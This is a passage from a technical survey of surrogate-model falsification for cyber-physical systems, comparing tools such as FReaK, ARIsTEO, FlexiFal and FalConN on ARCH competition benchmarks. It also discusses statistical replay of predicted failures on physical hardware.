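ARIsTEO searches its surrogate by trial and error, so it can miss the surrogate's worst trace. *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models* (Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2024) uses a type of surrogate for which a solver can compute the worst trace. Its tool, FReaK, relies on Bernard Koopman's 1931 idea that a nonlinear system can become linear if the state includes extra quantities computed from the original ones.

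Take a system with two variables:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = 0.5\,y_t + x_t^2.$$

The square makes it nonlinear. Now add a third variable, $z = x^2$. Since $(0.9x)^2 = 0.81x^2$, the new variable follows its own linear rule, and so does everything else:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = 0.5\,y_t + z_t, \qquad z_{t+1} = 0.81\,z_t.$$

This lifted system has exactly the same traces as the original. Few systems have an exact linear version with finitely many variables, and control inputs make one harder to obtain. If the first rule were $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t$, then $z_{t+1}$ would contain the product $x_t u_t$, which is not linear. In practice, engineers choose a set of extra variables and fit the linear rules to recorded traces by least squares, accepting some error.

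FReaK's extra variables are random Fourier features, which are cosines of randomly weighted sums of the original variables. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that uses at most 20 of them and tunes the remaining settings automatically. Its model usually takes one step for each value of the input signal, so a 100-second run with ten input values becomes ten steps of 10 seconds. One step per value was too coarse for a fuel controller, which needed 1-second steps.

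The loop has four steps.

1. Simulate the system and fit the lifted linear model.
2. Compute the model's reachable set, meaning every state that it can enter from the allowed starts under the allowed inputs. Efficient methods exist for this when the model is linear.
3. Find the trace in that set with the lowest robustness value.
4. Run its start state and inputs on the simulator. If the run breaks the requirement, report it. Otherwise add the data, refit and repeat.

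Step 3 is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A trace breaks the requirement "the speed always stays below 120" if the speed reaches 120 at any moment, so the program needs a yes/no variable for each moment to mark where the failure should occur. More complicated requirements need more of these variables, and solving time can grow exponentially with their number.

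Bak and colleagues tested FReaK on the benchmarks of a 2022 falsification competition. On 16 of 19, it needed fewer simulations on average than any competing tool. It also reliably found violations on three benchmarks where no participant had done so consistently.

Their follow-up, *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues, 2025), removes the yes/no variables by using a weighted version of the robustness value. It also adds weights to the Koopman fit to compensate for the model's inaccuracies. Some data then count more than others, so a model too simple to match every run can still be accurate where accuracy matters most. In the car example, giving the full-throttle run more weight would have removed the false alarm sooner. The two changes cut computing time and the number of simulations.

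### Which traces to replay

ARIsTEO and FReaK also differ in what they do when the surrogate predicts no violation. FReaK always runs the surrogate's least safe trace on the simulator, even if the surrogate predicts that it is safe. Menghi and colleagues write that ARIsTEO replays only tests that fail on the surrogate. Their pseudocode doesn't handle the case where the search finds no failing test. The search then returns nothing, and the next line has no input to run.

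Always replaying the least safe trace can catch failures that the surrogate doesn't predict. Suppose the car's first run, at 50% throttle, had reached only 55 km/h. The surrogate would then predict 110 km/h at full throttle, 10 below the limit. If the simulated car actually reaches 125 km/h, a tool that replays only predicted violations would miss the failure, but one that always replays the least safe trace would run the simulator at full throttle and find it immediately.

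Always replaying the least safe trace does not guarantee finding a failure either. Suppose the car breaks the limit only at 70% throttle, perhaps because of how it changes gear, and reaches 115 at full throttle. The straight-line surrogate always predicts the highest speed at full throttle, so the tool repeats that run until the budget runs out. In a deterministic simulator, the repeats add no information. The method finds a missed failure only if it lies where the surrogate predicts the smallest safety margin, and a badly wrong surrogate may predict that margin somewhere else.

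The neural-network version of FlexiFal, the tool from *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, replays only predicted violations. Another version fits a decision tree that predicts robustness from the start state and inputs, without predicting the states in between. If no branch of the tree predicts a violation, this version still runs simulations, guided by the branch whose prediction is closest to zero. If these find no violation, it collects more data and retrains the tree.

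### The ARCH competition

Since 2017, developers of falsification tools have compared them in the annual ARCH competition, named after a workshop on verifying systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. The models include the automatic transmission, five cars following one another, an F-16's ground-avoidance system, a steam condenser and a pacemaker. Each team runs its tool ten times per requirement on its own machines, with at most 1,500 simulations per run, and submits the inputs the tool found. An organiser then reruns those inputs if the validation software supports the model.

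The main measures are how many of the ten runs found a violation and the average number of simulations those successful runs needed. Because the average leaves out failed runs, a tool that succeeds rarely but quickly can look efficient. Neither measure includes the time spent fitting surrogates or solving optimisation problems. Khandait, Formica and colleagues (2024), in *ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report*, dropped a column on simulation time because teams had calculated it in different ways. Counting simulations makes sense for a slow model like the satellite, but the competition models run much faster, so FReaK's solver time might matter more there.

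The 2025 edition had three tools that refit surrogates: ARIsTEO, FlexiFal and FReaK. When teams could choose the shape of the input signals, FReaK reported results on 21 requirements and found a violation of each in all ten runs. It needed the fewest simulations on all but one, a rule about the gaps between the five cars, where it needed 48 and random sampling needed 29. It was also the only tool to violate the steam condenser's requirement, after an average of 45 simulations.

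FReaK did less well when the rules fixed the shape of the inputs. It needed 103 simulations on one gear-change requirement, while random sampling needed 48. On a requirement about the five cars, it succeeded in only seven of ten runs.

FReaK did not take part in 2026. The new entrants were CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning on the simulator itself, and GLLMPro, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to generate inputs. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmarks as the year before, so FReaK's 2025 results are still comparable. The table gives the average number of simulations per successful run with the fixed input format. All ten runs succeeded unless the table shows otherwise.

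| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO (2026) | FlexiFal (2026) | FReaK (2025) | CRLFal (2026) | GLLMPro (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 s | none found | none found | no result | 4.5 | 30.7 | 1 |
| Engine speed below 4,750 for 10 s | 18.8 | 22.2 | 64.0 | 2.2 | 20.7 | 1 |
| At least 2.5 s in first gear after each change into it | 20.5 | 13.5 | 77.5 | 17.7 | 40.7 | 36.4 |
| Speed below 50 for 8 s if engine speed stays below 3,000 | 472.2 | 981.8 (4 of 10) | 265.0 | 17.4 | 53.3 | 316.7 (9 of 10) |
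| Gap between the last two cars at most 40 | 16.4 | 8.5 | 192.0 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| Nested timing rule on that gap | 37.4 | 33.4 | 450.0 | 47.5 | 4.5 | 250.9 (7 of 10) |

Refitting a surrogate is evidently not enough by itself to beat direct search. FReaK usually does much better than random sampling, but ARIsTEO often does only about as well and sometimes worse. In the competition, ARIsTEO uses an arx model with only two past outputs and two past inputs, which is very unlikely to reproduce a gearbox's behavior. FlexiFal nearly always succeeds but usually needs many more simulations than random sampling, partly because it must collect a dataset before building a tree.

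Small differences in the table mean little. The organisers describe the same ARIsTEO set-up in both years, yet its average rose from 6.9 to 13.5 for the first-gear requirement and from 16.7 to 33.4 for the nested timing rule. They declared no winner in either year, partly because some teams tuned their tools for each requirement and some tools could not handle every benchmark.

Language models are the strongest new competition for surrogates. GLLMPro found a violation of the speed limit on its first simulation in all ten runs, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report that their language-model tool usually does the same on six requirements. No surrogate can do this, because it needs data from at least one simulation before it can predict anything. A language model can use the names of the signals. If the input is "throttle" and the requirement limits "speed", full throttle is an obvious first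 guess. The models may also have seen these benchmarks in training, since they have been public for years. On the requirement that combines engine speed with vehicle speed, where the obvious guess doesn't work, GLLMPro needed 317 simulations and still failed once, while FReaK needed 17.

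## Neural differential equations as the learned model

ARIsTEO keeps whatever equation structure its user chose, and FReaK's surrogate has to be linear. If a system fits neither form, the tools can keep producing false alarms however much data they collect. A neural network can fit a much wider range of behaviour but is harder to search, so Kötz and colleagues' tool, FalConN, trains a network, translates it into a short formula and searches the formula instead.

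The "real system" is a simulator of a magnet that floats above a coil. A neural network controller adjusts the current in the coil so that the magnet's height follows a reference value between 1 and 3. FalConN searches for changes to the reference that make the magnet violate a requirement.

### From recorded runs to a formula

A neural differential equation is a learned dynamics model in which the network gives the state's rate of change instead of the next state:

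$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f_{\text{known}}(x, u, t) + f_\theta(x, u, t)$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ is the input, $f_{\text{known}}$ is any physics the engineers can write down, and $f_\theta$ is the network. A numerical solver turns the equation into a trace by starting at the initial state, moving a short way at the current rate, recomputing the rate, and repeating. The magnet's state is its height and velocity. Velocity is the rate of change of height, so the network only has to supply the acceleration.

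To train the network, FalConN solves the equation for each recorded run and adjusts the weights to reduce the mean squared error between the predicted and recorded traces. Tiny errors in the acceleration therefore count heavily if they add up over the run.

The next step is symbolic regression, which searches for the form of an equation as well as its coefficients. FalConN uses a genetic algorithm to build expressions from the four arithmetic operations, exponentials, sines and cosines. The algorithm looks for expressions that reproduce the accelerations the network predicts at many states, including some that no run has reached.

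Training a network first is useful even when the end product is a formula, because symbolic regression needs accelerations and the runs record only heights. Calculating accelerations from successive heights magnifies any measurement error. With readings 0.01 seconds apart, errors of 0.001 in the heights can change the calculated acceleration by as much as 40. The network's accelerations are smooth and available at any state, but far from the recorded runs they are extrapolations, which the formula reproduces.

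The formula that best matches the accelerations doesn't always predict the best traces. In one example, the closest match had a complexity of 30, which is roughly a count of its terms and operators, but a formula of complexity 23 reproduced the recorded traces better. FalConN chooses by the traces. It also rejects formulas that don't depend on the reference and formulas that become unstable in simulation. Kötz and colleagues left out logarithms and square roots because the later search might stray to values where these are undefined, and crash. (They kept division, which has the same problem at zero.)

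### Finding the worst input

Optimal control is the mathematics of choosing inputs over time to make some quantity as large or as small as possible. Here the quantity is the robustness value. FalConN divides the run into steps of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds and treats the reference and the state at every step as unknowns. A constraint ties each state to the next:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{h}{2}\bigl(f(x_k, u_k) + f(x_{k+1}, u_{k+1})\bigr)$$

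Here $h$ is the length of the step and $f$ is the rate of change that the formula gives, so the state moves at the average of the rates at the two ends of the step. The optimiser SNOPT then searches for values of the unknowns that satisfy all these constraints and give the lowest robustness value.

The network is translated into a short formula because SNOPT requires derivatives, which measure how each constraint changes when an unknown changes slightly. A short formula gives these exactly and with little computation. Kötz and colleagues write that searching the network directly would avoid the accuracy lost in this translation, but they expected a much harder optimisation problem and did not try it.

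The robustness value causes a difficulty of its own, because it consists of minimums and maximums, which have sharp corners where no derivative exists. FalConN replaces them with smooth approximations. For the minimum, this is

$$\min(a_1, \dots, a_m) \approx -\frac{1}{k}\log\left(e^{-k a_1} + \dots + e^{-k a_m}\right)$$

The approximation becomes exact as $k$ grows, but a large $k$ brings the sharp corners back. Kötz and colleagues used $k = 2$, which gives a coarse approximation. If a trace has a margin of 0.1 at each of two moments, the true minimum is 0.1 and the approximation is −0.25. This error of 0.35 matters because the magnet's tolerances are no larger than 0.125.

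A false alarm can therefore come from the network, the formula, the time steps or the smoothing. Retraining on more data can correct errors in the network and the formula, but not those caused by the time steps or the smoothing. None of these errors can affect a reported violation, because FalConN runs the input on the simulator and computes the exact robustness value. In the pseudocode, FalConN does this in every round, whatever value the optimiser predicted, so like FReaK it can find a failure that the model narrowly failed to predict.

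### What to retrain on

If the simulator's run is safe, FalConN adds it to the data and trains a new network from scratch on every run so far, to avoid a bias towards the earliest ones. Each round of training makes 300 passes through the data. If the weights carried over, then by the fifth round the network would have had 1,500 passes over the first run but only 300 over the newest, the run that exposed its latest error. Retraining from scratch is practical because the network has only two hidden layers, of 16 and 8 neurons.

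FalConN also holds no data back for validation. Engineers normally set some data aside and stop training when the error on it starts to rise, a sign that the network is memorising its training examples. With a budget of ten experiments, setting aside even one would remove a large share of the data, so FalConN trains on all of them for a fixed time. Overfitting can therefore go unnoticed. Each replay tests the old network before the new one trains on it, but only on the one input that the search picked.

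Known physics can make up for some of the missing data. For a magnet, engineers could put gravity into $f_{\text{known}}$ and leave the magnetic force to the network. The network then has less to learn, and the known part stays correct even in states that no run has reached. Kötz and colleagues set $f_{\text{known}}$ to zero in their tests to keep the comparison with other tools fair, so they did not measure how much known physics helps.

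### The levitating magnet

The first requirement is that whenever the magnet's height differs from the reference by more than 0.005 plus 3% of the reference, it must begin a full second inside that tolerance within 2 seconds. The second requirement is the same, but with 4% instead of 3%. The third covers only the first three seconds, in which the magnet must rise above 3.2 and then settle near 2.

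Kötz and colleagues ran FalConN ten times on each requirement, with at most ten experiments per run. They took the other tools' results from the 2024 ARCH competition. FReaK was the strongest of those tools on the magnet and succeeded in all ten runs in every case. The table gives the average number of simulations per successful run.

| Requirement | FalConN | FReaK, free input format | FReaK, fixed input format |
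|---|---|---|---|
| Settling, 3% tolerance | 3.0 (10 of 10) | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| Settling, 4% tolerance | 2.4 (10 of 10) | 30.9 | 534.0 |
| First three seconds | 4.8 (6 of 10) | 192.3 | 165.3 |

FalConN never needed more than four rounds on the settling requirements. Its average of 4.8 simulations for the third requirement excludes four failed runs. Counting ten simulations for each of those, FalConN used about 69 simulations to find six violations, or between 11 and 12 per violation, which is still far fewer than FReaK used.

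But the tools were solving different problems. Khandait and colleagues report that the competition's rules require jumps in the reference to be at least 3 seconds apart in the free format and allow exactly three constant segments in 40 seconds in the fixed format. FalConN could change the reference at every step, and its counterexamples to the settling requirements change it rapidly. If the reference jumps between 1 and 3 every half second, no magnet can stay within tolerance for a full second, whatever the controller does. The 3-second rule leaves just enough time for the requirement's 2 seconds of settling and 1 second of holding still. FalConN's low counts on the first two requirements are therefore weak evidence that its model is better. Its count on the third is more informative because the reference can only move between 1.95 and 2.05, though FalConN had more freedom there too.

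The experiments also provide little evidence about retraining. When FalConN needed more than one round, it was usually because SNOPT had failed to solve the optimisation problem, not because the model was wrong. A new run and a new formula then gave SNOPT a slightly different problem to try.

A failed optimisation still produces an input, and sometimes that input violates the requirement in the simulator. Kötz and colleagues call this a fluke. They add the run to the training data but continue the search without counting it as a success. They wanted to measure the method, and an input from an unfinished calculation is closer to a lucky guess than to a product of the method. An engineer testing a real controller would have no reason to discard the input, since the violation did happen. FalConN might therefore stop sooner in ordinary use than the table suggests.

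### Systems that switch modes

Kötz and colleagues chose the magnet because it was the only competition model with several requirements and no switching between modes. Many systems do switch modes, including the competition's model of five cars. The first car follows the throttle and brake inputs, and each of the others switches between keeping its speed, chasing the car in front and braking, depending on the gap. A car starts chasing at a larger gap than the one at which it stops chasing, so at a gap of 12 it may or may not be chasing. A single equation that takes only positions and speeds as input cannot be correct in both cases.

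*Learning Neural Hybrid Surrogates for Gradient-Based Falsification* (Kötz and Åkesson, May 2026) presents an extension that learns a separate differential equation for each mode. The model is called a neural hybrid automaton.

1. Cut each recorded run into segments at the moments when the system seems to switch.
2. Train one network to assign each segment to a mode, and at the same time train a network for each mode to reproduce its segments. A penalty discourages the model from putting neighbouring segments in the same mode.
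3. Use the states at the switching moments to learn the conditions for switching. Try a linear condition first, and a nonlinear one only if that does not fit.

The user has to guess the number of modes. Kötz and Åkesson guessed three, although the cars in this benchmark never reach the braking mode. The spare mode went unused in the trained model, so guessing too high is fairly harmless. However, the model would also lack any mode that the cars could enter but did not enter in the recorded runs, and failures in that mode would be missed.

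The extension drops the formula and computes derivatives by working back through the simulation of the learned model, which the earlier paper had avoided. These derivatives are valid only if a small change to the input leaves the order of the modes unchanged, so a search can get stuck on one order, and its starting point matters a great deal. Kötz and Åkesson try a batch of random inputs on the model, divide each predicted robustness value by the input's distance from the training inputs, and start from the input with the lowest result. They intend this to favour inputs that are both dangerous and unfamiliar, but the rule as printed does so only for positive values. Two inputs with a predicted value of −1, at distances of 1 and 10, score −1 and −0.1, so the search would start from the more familiar one.

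The extension also changes the training data, using only the last five runs to save time and to keep training from settling on a poor solution. The model adapts quickly as a result, but an error that one run corrected can return once that run is no longer among the last five. This also affects whether the loop converges.

The table compares the extension with other tools on the cars. Kötz and Åkesson ran the extension five times per requirement with a budget of 20 simulations. Most competition entries had a budget of 1,500, and CRLFal, the reinforcement-learning tool from the 2026 competition, had 100. All runs succeeded unless the table shows otherwise.

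| Requirement | Random | FReaK (2024) | Kötz and Åkesson | CRLFal (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1: last gap at most 40 | 16.4 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| CC2: last gap reaches 15 within every 30 s | 12.4 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| CC3: first gap stays within 20, or last gap reaches 40 | 19.6 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| CC4: last gap never small for long | none found | 1,349.9 | none found | 43.6 (8 of 10) |
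| CC5: nested timing rule | 37.4 | 47.5 | 10.6 | 4.5 |
| CCx: all four gaps above 7.5 for 50 s | 396.7 (6 of 10) | 1,723.6 (7 of 10) | 19 (1 of 5) | 39.8 |

On the first three requirements, FReaK's linear surrogate needed fewer simulations than the neural one, so modelling the modes had no visible benefit there, though it may have helped on CC5. Kötz and Åkesson attribute the poor results on CC4 and CCx to the small budget, and CRLFal's averages of about 40 simulations fit that explanation. But they did not test a larger budget or a longer window of training data, so the window's length could also be a cause.

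Kötz and Åkesson add in a footnote that the competition's model of the cars differs in some details from the published original. When they tried a corrected version, every requirement failed almost immediately. The difficulty of CC4 and CCx thus depends on details of the simulator, and a failure that takes over a thousand simulations to find in one version may be easy to find in another.

They write, "The algorithm is not complete, but remains sound." Sound here means that every violation the method reports has happened in the system under test, because the method always replays the input there first. It is not complete because it can miss violations that exist, as CC4 demonstrates. In formal verification, a sound verifier is usually one that never declares an unsafe system safe, which this method does not guarantee.

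### Removing false alarms instead of learning from them

NNFal, the neural half of FlexiFal, trains its network only once and removes each false alarm from the allowed inputs. The network, described in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, takes the start state, the whole input signal and a time, and predicts the state at that time in a single calculation. NNFal searches the network for counterexamples using either adversarial attacks, designed to find small changes that fool image classifiers, or tools for verifying neural networks.

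Removing false alarms instead of retraining saves a lot of time. NNFal's networks have five to seven hidden layers, most with 512 neurons in the first, and training took up to 4.3 hours. For one requirement on an oscillator, NNFal removed as many as five false alarms in a single run, yet the search and replays took only 72 seconds on average. Retraining after each of the five, at 0.3 hours each, would have added an hour and a half. Removing a false alarm also loses no real counterexample, because the simulator is deterministic and the replay has already shown that this input causes no violation.

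The model is still wrong. The car from the first section brakes at 6 m/s², but its network has learned 4. If the car can start at any speed up to 20 m/s, the network predicts that it will fail to stop within 40 m from any speed above 17.9 m/s. The real car stops in time from all of them. Removing 20 m/s still leaves 19.99, 19.98 and infinitely many other speeds that produce false alarms. Retraining once on the recorded stop could remove the false alarms across the whole range. Removing a band of speeds around each false alarm would also be faster than removing single speeds, but the band might contain a real failure.

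The error also carries over to other requirements. NNFal lets engineers reuse a trained network to check a new requirement, but the list of removed points applies only to the old one. The network may produce the same false alarm again for a requirement with a slightly different limit. Removing points also does nothing about missed failures, whereas retraining on a new trace can at least correct nearby predictions that cause either kind of error.

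NNFal therefore depends on getting the network right the first time, and it uses a lot of data to do so. The training set for the five cars had 33.3 million rows. Kötz and Åkesson's comparison lists NNFal with an average of 1.22 simulations on CC1, a figure taken from the 2024 competition. Unlike FalConN's counts, that figure evidently leaves out the simulations that produced the training data.

In the 2025 tests, NNFal found violations of 14 of 37 requirements. It could not attempt 13 of them, because it only handles requirements of the form "never enter this region". The decision-tree version of FlexiFal, which does retrain, found violations of 23 of the 24 requirements that NNFal could attempt. This is not a clean test of retraining, since the tree predicts robustness instead of states and the experimenters allowed it only one retraining. The NNFal team had also picked its network sizes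 by how often they led to real violations on a fixed set of problems, which should have helped NNFal. The team entered the decision-tree version in the 2026 competition.

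## Replaying on physical systems with noise and risk

NNFal can discard an input after one harmless replay because its simulator always gives the same result, but a physical system may give different results for the same input. Suppose the car from the first section, which brakes at 6 m/s² and must stop within 40 m, can start braking at up to 22 m/s. It needs 40.3 m to stop from 22 m/s, so a counterexample with that starting speed is real. But if the test driver reaches only 21.8 m/s, the car stops in 39.6 m and the counterexample looks like a false alarm. A damp patch or cold tyres could also change the result, and the recorded state may not include either.

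Software also adds variation. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes how communication delays and small changes in a neural controller's running time can give identical tests different outcomes. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes this variation, which also affects simulators, from the reality gap (the difference between simulated and real behaviour). Retraining can correct a model's errors, but the system will still vary between identical tests.

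Physical replays are also slow and sometimes destructive. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) searches for failures only in simulation because a search on hardware would cost too much, especially if failures damaged the robot.

### Predicted failures on a test track

In tests by Fremont and colleagues, five of the eight runs of predicted failures were unsafe, a recurrence rate of 62.5%, and 14 of the 15 runs of cases that were safe in simulation stayed safe (93.3%). These percentages are shares of runs, although the paper's introduction describes them as shares of test cases. Counted by case, both predicted failures recurred at least once, and one of the five safe cases failed at least once. Both samples are small, and even if the eight runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the recurrence rate would extend from about 24% to 91%.

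The team lists several possible reasons for the differences. GPS error could shift the car's starting point, the simulated laser scanner returned fewer points than the real one, and the driving software ran on different computers. The equipment could not release the pedestrian dummy automatically after a set delay, so someone watched a countdown and released it by hand.

To allow for the timing errors, they simulated four track runs five times each, using the actual timings from the track. The worst mismatch between traces, in metres or seconds, averaged 5 to 11 between track and simulation, but only 1 to 4 between simulations of the same test. Most of the gap therefore had causes other than the hand-triggering and the variation between simulations. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight slope badly.

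A system can break the same requirement for different reasons on different replays of a confirmed counterexample, so a repeated violation does not prove that the same fault caused it. In one unsafe run of the first predicted failure, the software did not detect the dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it. In another, the planner probably caused the violation by repeatedly switching between yielding and overtaking.

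Drone tests confirmed failures at a similar rate. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), four of six failures found in simulation recurred on a real six-rotor drone, and the other two apparently came from a poor simulation of the geofence, the virtual boundary around the flight area. But simulation can miss failures much more often than it did on Fremont and colleagues' track. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) reports that 28 of the perturbations that sent the physical robot out of bounds, about a third, had looked harmless in simulation.

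### How many harmless runs refute a counterexample?

Suppose a model predicts that a certain start state and input sequence lead to a crash with probability 0.3. If the model is right, one replay will be safe with probability 0.7. A single harmless run is therefore the result that the model itself makes most likely, and it refutes nothing. Five safe runs in a row have probability 0.17, eight have 0.058, and nine have

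$$0.7^9 \approx 0.04.$$

By the usual 5% standard, it takes nine safe runs in a row to reject the prediction.

Those nine runs are evidence only against a crash probability of 0.3 or more. If the real probability is 0.1, nine safe runs in a row would still happen 39% of the time. By the same standard, it would take 299 safe runs to show that a car crashes in fewer than 1% of runs, which is 50 to 75 hours of driving at the 10 to 15 minutes per run that Fremont and colleagues needed. *HIFuzz* (2023) describes a drone bug that appeared in about one of every seven real take-offs and never in the simulator. A team would need 20 clean take-offs in a row before it could reasonably conclude that such a bug was gone.

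These figures assume independent runs. Nine runs on the same dry afternoon with the same warm tyres provide less evidence than nine independent runs would. Failures are easier to interpret. If the requirement is that the car must never crash, one crash shows that the car doesn't meet it.

Retraining too early can make the model miss a real failure. Suppose a car stops in 35 m on 70% of runs and in 45 m on the other 30%, and the limit is 40 m. A network that predicts a single stopping distance and minimises squared error will learn the average, 38 m, which is within the limit. More replays only bring its prediction closer to 38 m. The retrained model then no longer predicts a failure that it had correctly predicted before. A model that predicts probabilities can represent both outcomes, but checking those probabilities takes repeated runs.

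### LAR: testing a predicted probability

The 2016 method of Wang and colleagues, called LAR for "learning, abstraction and refinement", includes such a check. Its requirements limit the probability of ever reaching a bad state to some value $r$. A counterexample is a set of paths through the learned Markov chain whose probabilities add up to more than $r$, because no single trace can break such a requirement. LAR must then check whether the real system also follows those paths with a total probability above $r$.

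LAR runs the system again and again, and after each run it updates the ratio

$$\frac{(r+\delta)^d\,(1-r-\delta)^{n-d}}{(r-\delta)^d\,(1-r+\delta)^{n-d}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs so far, $d$ is the number that followed one of the counterexample's paths, and $\delta$ is a small margin. The ratio compares how well the results fit a probability slightly above $r$ with how well they fit one slightly below. Wang and colleagues allowed a 5% chance of each kind of error, so LAR accepts the counterexample if the ratio reaches 19, rejects it as spurious if the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise runs the system again.

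With $r = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, each run that follows the counterexample multiplies the ratio by 1.4, and every other run multiplies it by 0.87. The test confirms the counterexample after nine runs in a row that follow it and rejects it after 21 in a row that don't. Rejection takes more than the nine safe runs above because the test has to distinguish 0.25 from 0.35 and limit both kinds of error. If the true probability is very close to 0.3, the test needs about 180 runs on average. That is easy in a simulator, but at Fremont and colleagues' pace it would take more than seven half-days on the track. Better statistics can help somewhat. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a test for comparing two robot controllers that needs up to 32% fewer trials than other run-by-run tests.

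If the counterexample is spurious, LAR looks for the transition whose probability in the chain most exceeds its frequency in the recorded traces. Suppose the chain moves from "tank low" to "tank empty" in 10% of steps, but the recorded plant does so in only 4%. The "low" cell may contain both states with the inlet valve open and states with it shut. LAR sorts the recorded states in that cell by whether "empty" came next, and its classifier splits the cell along a linear boundary between the two groups. If no linear boundary works, LAR tries the transition with the next largest excess. If none works for any transition, it stops without a verdict.

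Wang and colleagues ran long simulations of the water plant to measure the probability of the raw water tank running too low, then set the maximum permitted probability 20% above the measured value.

| Configuration | Permitted maximum | Long simulation | Learned chain | Rounds | States in chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.171 | 0.200 | 7 | 274 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.139 | 0.141 | 12 | 930 |
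| 3 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.227 | 20 | 974 |

LAR correctly reported that all three requirements held. Two earlier learning methods, which don't refine their abstraction, either produced no model within two hours or estimated the probability as 1. But the measured probability was always below the limit, so every counterexample LAR found was spurious, and the experiments don't show how well it recognises a real violation.

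The third chain's large error is unsurprising given how little data LAR had. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues derive a conservative bound on how often the traces must visit each state for every transition probability to be accurate. (The printed formula has the fraction inside its logarithm upside down.) For 974 states, an error of at most 0.05 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 3,500 visits per state, or 3.4 million steps in all, compared with 20,000 in the initial traces.

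### When nobody can restart the plant

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Towards 'Verifying' a Water Treatment System*, moved from the simulator to a real water treatment testbed. Restarting it many times was not practical, so they did no replays. Instead, they learned from the first four days of a seven-day log of normal operation and kept the last three for checking. When a learned chain broke a requirement, they counted how often the sensor had been out of range in those three days.

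The 47 requirements limited the share of time 24 sensors could spend outside their operating ranges. Nineteen kinds of violation never occurred in the training log, so the model had no examples to learn from, and the team assumed those requirements held. Of the other 28, they reported 24 as verified and 4 as violated.

However, the method used the three-day log only when a chain failed. At least three of the 24 "verified" requirements are clearly broken in that log. One allowed a conductivity reading to be above 260 for at most 72.5% of the time. The chain predicted 64.7%, but the reading was above 260 throughout the log. Checking the passes against the log as well would have exposed this missed failure without any new runs.

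A log is also weaker evidence than its length suggests. Wang and colleagues calculate their confidence as if each reading were a separate trial, but they note that most of the sensors change very slowly. Thousands of consecutive readings may record a single event. A log can test a particular counterexample only if the plant entered the right state by itself.

### Choosing twenty or thirty runs

With so few runs available, the engineers' choice of runs matters a great deal. In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) chose runs for two machines. One was a UR3E robot arm that pushed a T-shaped block to a target from different starting positions, with a budget of 20 runs. The other was a small F1-Tenth racing car that followed winding paths of different widths at different speeds, with a budget of 30.

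1. Simulate 900 start conditions at each of several noise levels, and mark those that fail.
2. Make the first real runs (10 for the arm, 20 for the car) under conditions that looked safe in simulation. Spread them out, and favour those that move the block widely or need sharp steering.
3. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the risk of an untried condition from the results of similar ones. Train it on the simulated failures and the real runs together.
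4. Divide the conditions it predicts to be safe into clusters. For the next real run, pick the cluster centre farthest from all earlier runs, then refit and repeat.

Parashar and colleagues tested the combined predictor on 20 new random runs per machine. For the arm, it caught 89% of the failures, compared with 11% for a predictor trained only on simulation. These percentages imply that nine of the test runs failed, so the combined predictor caught eight failures instead of one. Accuracy on the safe runs fell from 91% to 82%, which is one extra false alarm. For the car, the share of failures caught rose from 36% to 100%, with no false alarms. The simulation did not include the limits of the arm's reach or the way the car slides at speed.

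This procedure chooses every real run from the region where the current predictor predicts no failure, which is the opposite of replaying counterexamples. It looks for missed failures and, as far as the predictor is right, avoids deliberate crashes. But the simulated failures enter the training data as though they had happened, and no real run is aimed at checking them, so the simulator's false alarms can go uncorrected. The comparison is between 20 or 30 real runs and none, so it doesn't show that these runs were better than random ones.

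Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) made a stronger comparison in a follow-up, *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*. They tested a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot with 10 random runs and 20 chosen ones. About 60% of their runs were failures, against 50% for an established selection method. That difference could be due to chance, since there were only two repetitions, but their method also found severe failures where the established method found almost none.

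Their selection rule relies on the simulator only as far as simulated results correlate with predictions of real results. By their formula, even unlimited simulation reduces the variance of the risk estimate by at most the square of that correlation. In two of their driving tests, the correlations were about 0.5 and 0.15, which limits the reduction to about 25% and 2%. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a related method that corrects many simulated trials with a few paired real ones, saving only 20 to 25% of the hardware trials.

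### Safeguards and what they cost

Engineers who replay a predicted crash on a physical system have to prepare for it to happen. Fremont and colleagues tested on a track with a soft dummy and kept speeds below 30 mph. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* points out that a real car can also drive among virtual traffic. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) uses simulation to find the lowest-risk conditions and runs the real trials under those conditions, because a failed J-turn can roll the car over. Engineers can also use shields, which override unsafe actions during data collection.

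Each of these measures changes the test. Feeding a virtual pedestrian straight to the planner bypasses the detection software, whose failure probably caused the only collision in Fremont and colleagues' study. Driving slowly can hide the relevant physics. The F1-Tenth car behaved much like its simple model at low speed and differed from it only when it began to slide, so a slow replay would have made a real high-speed failure look like a false alarm.

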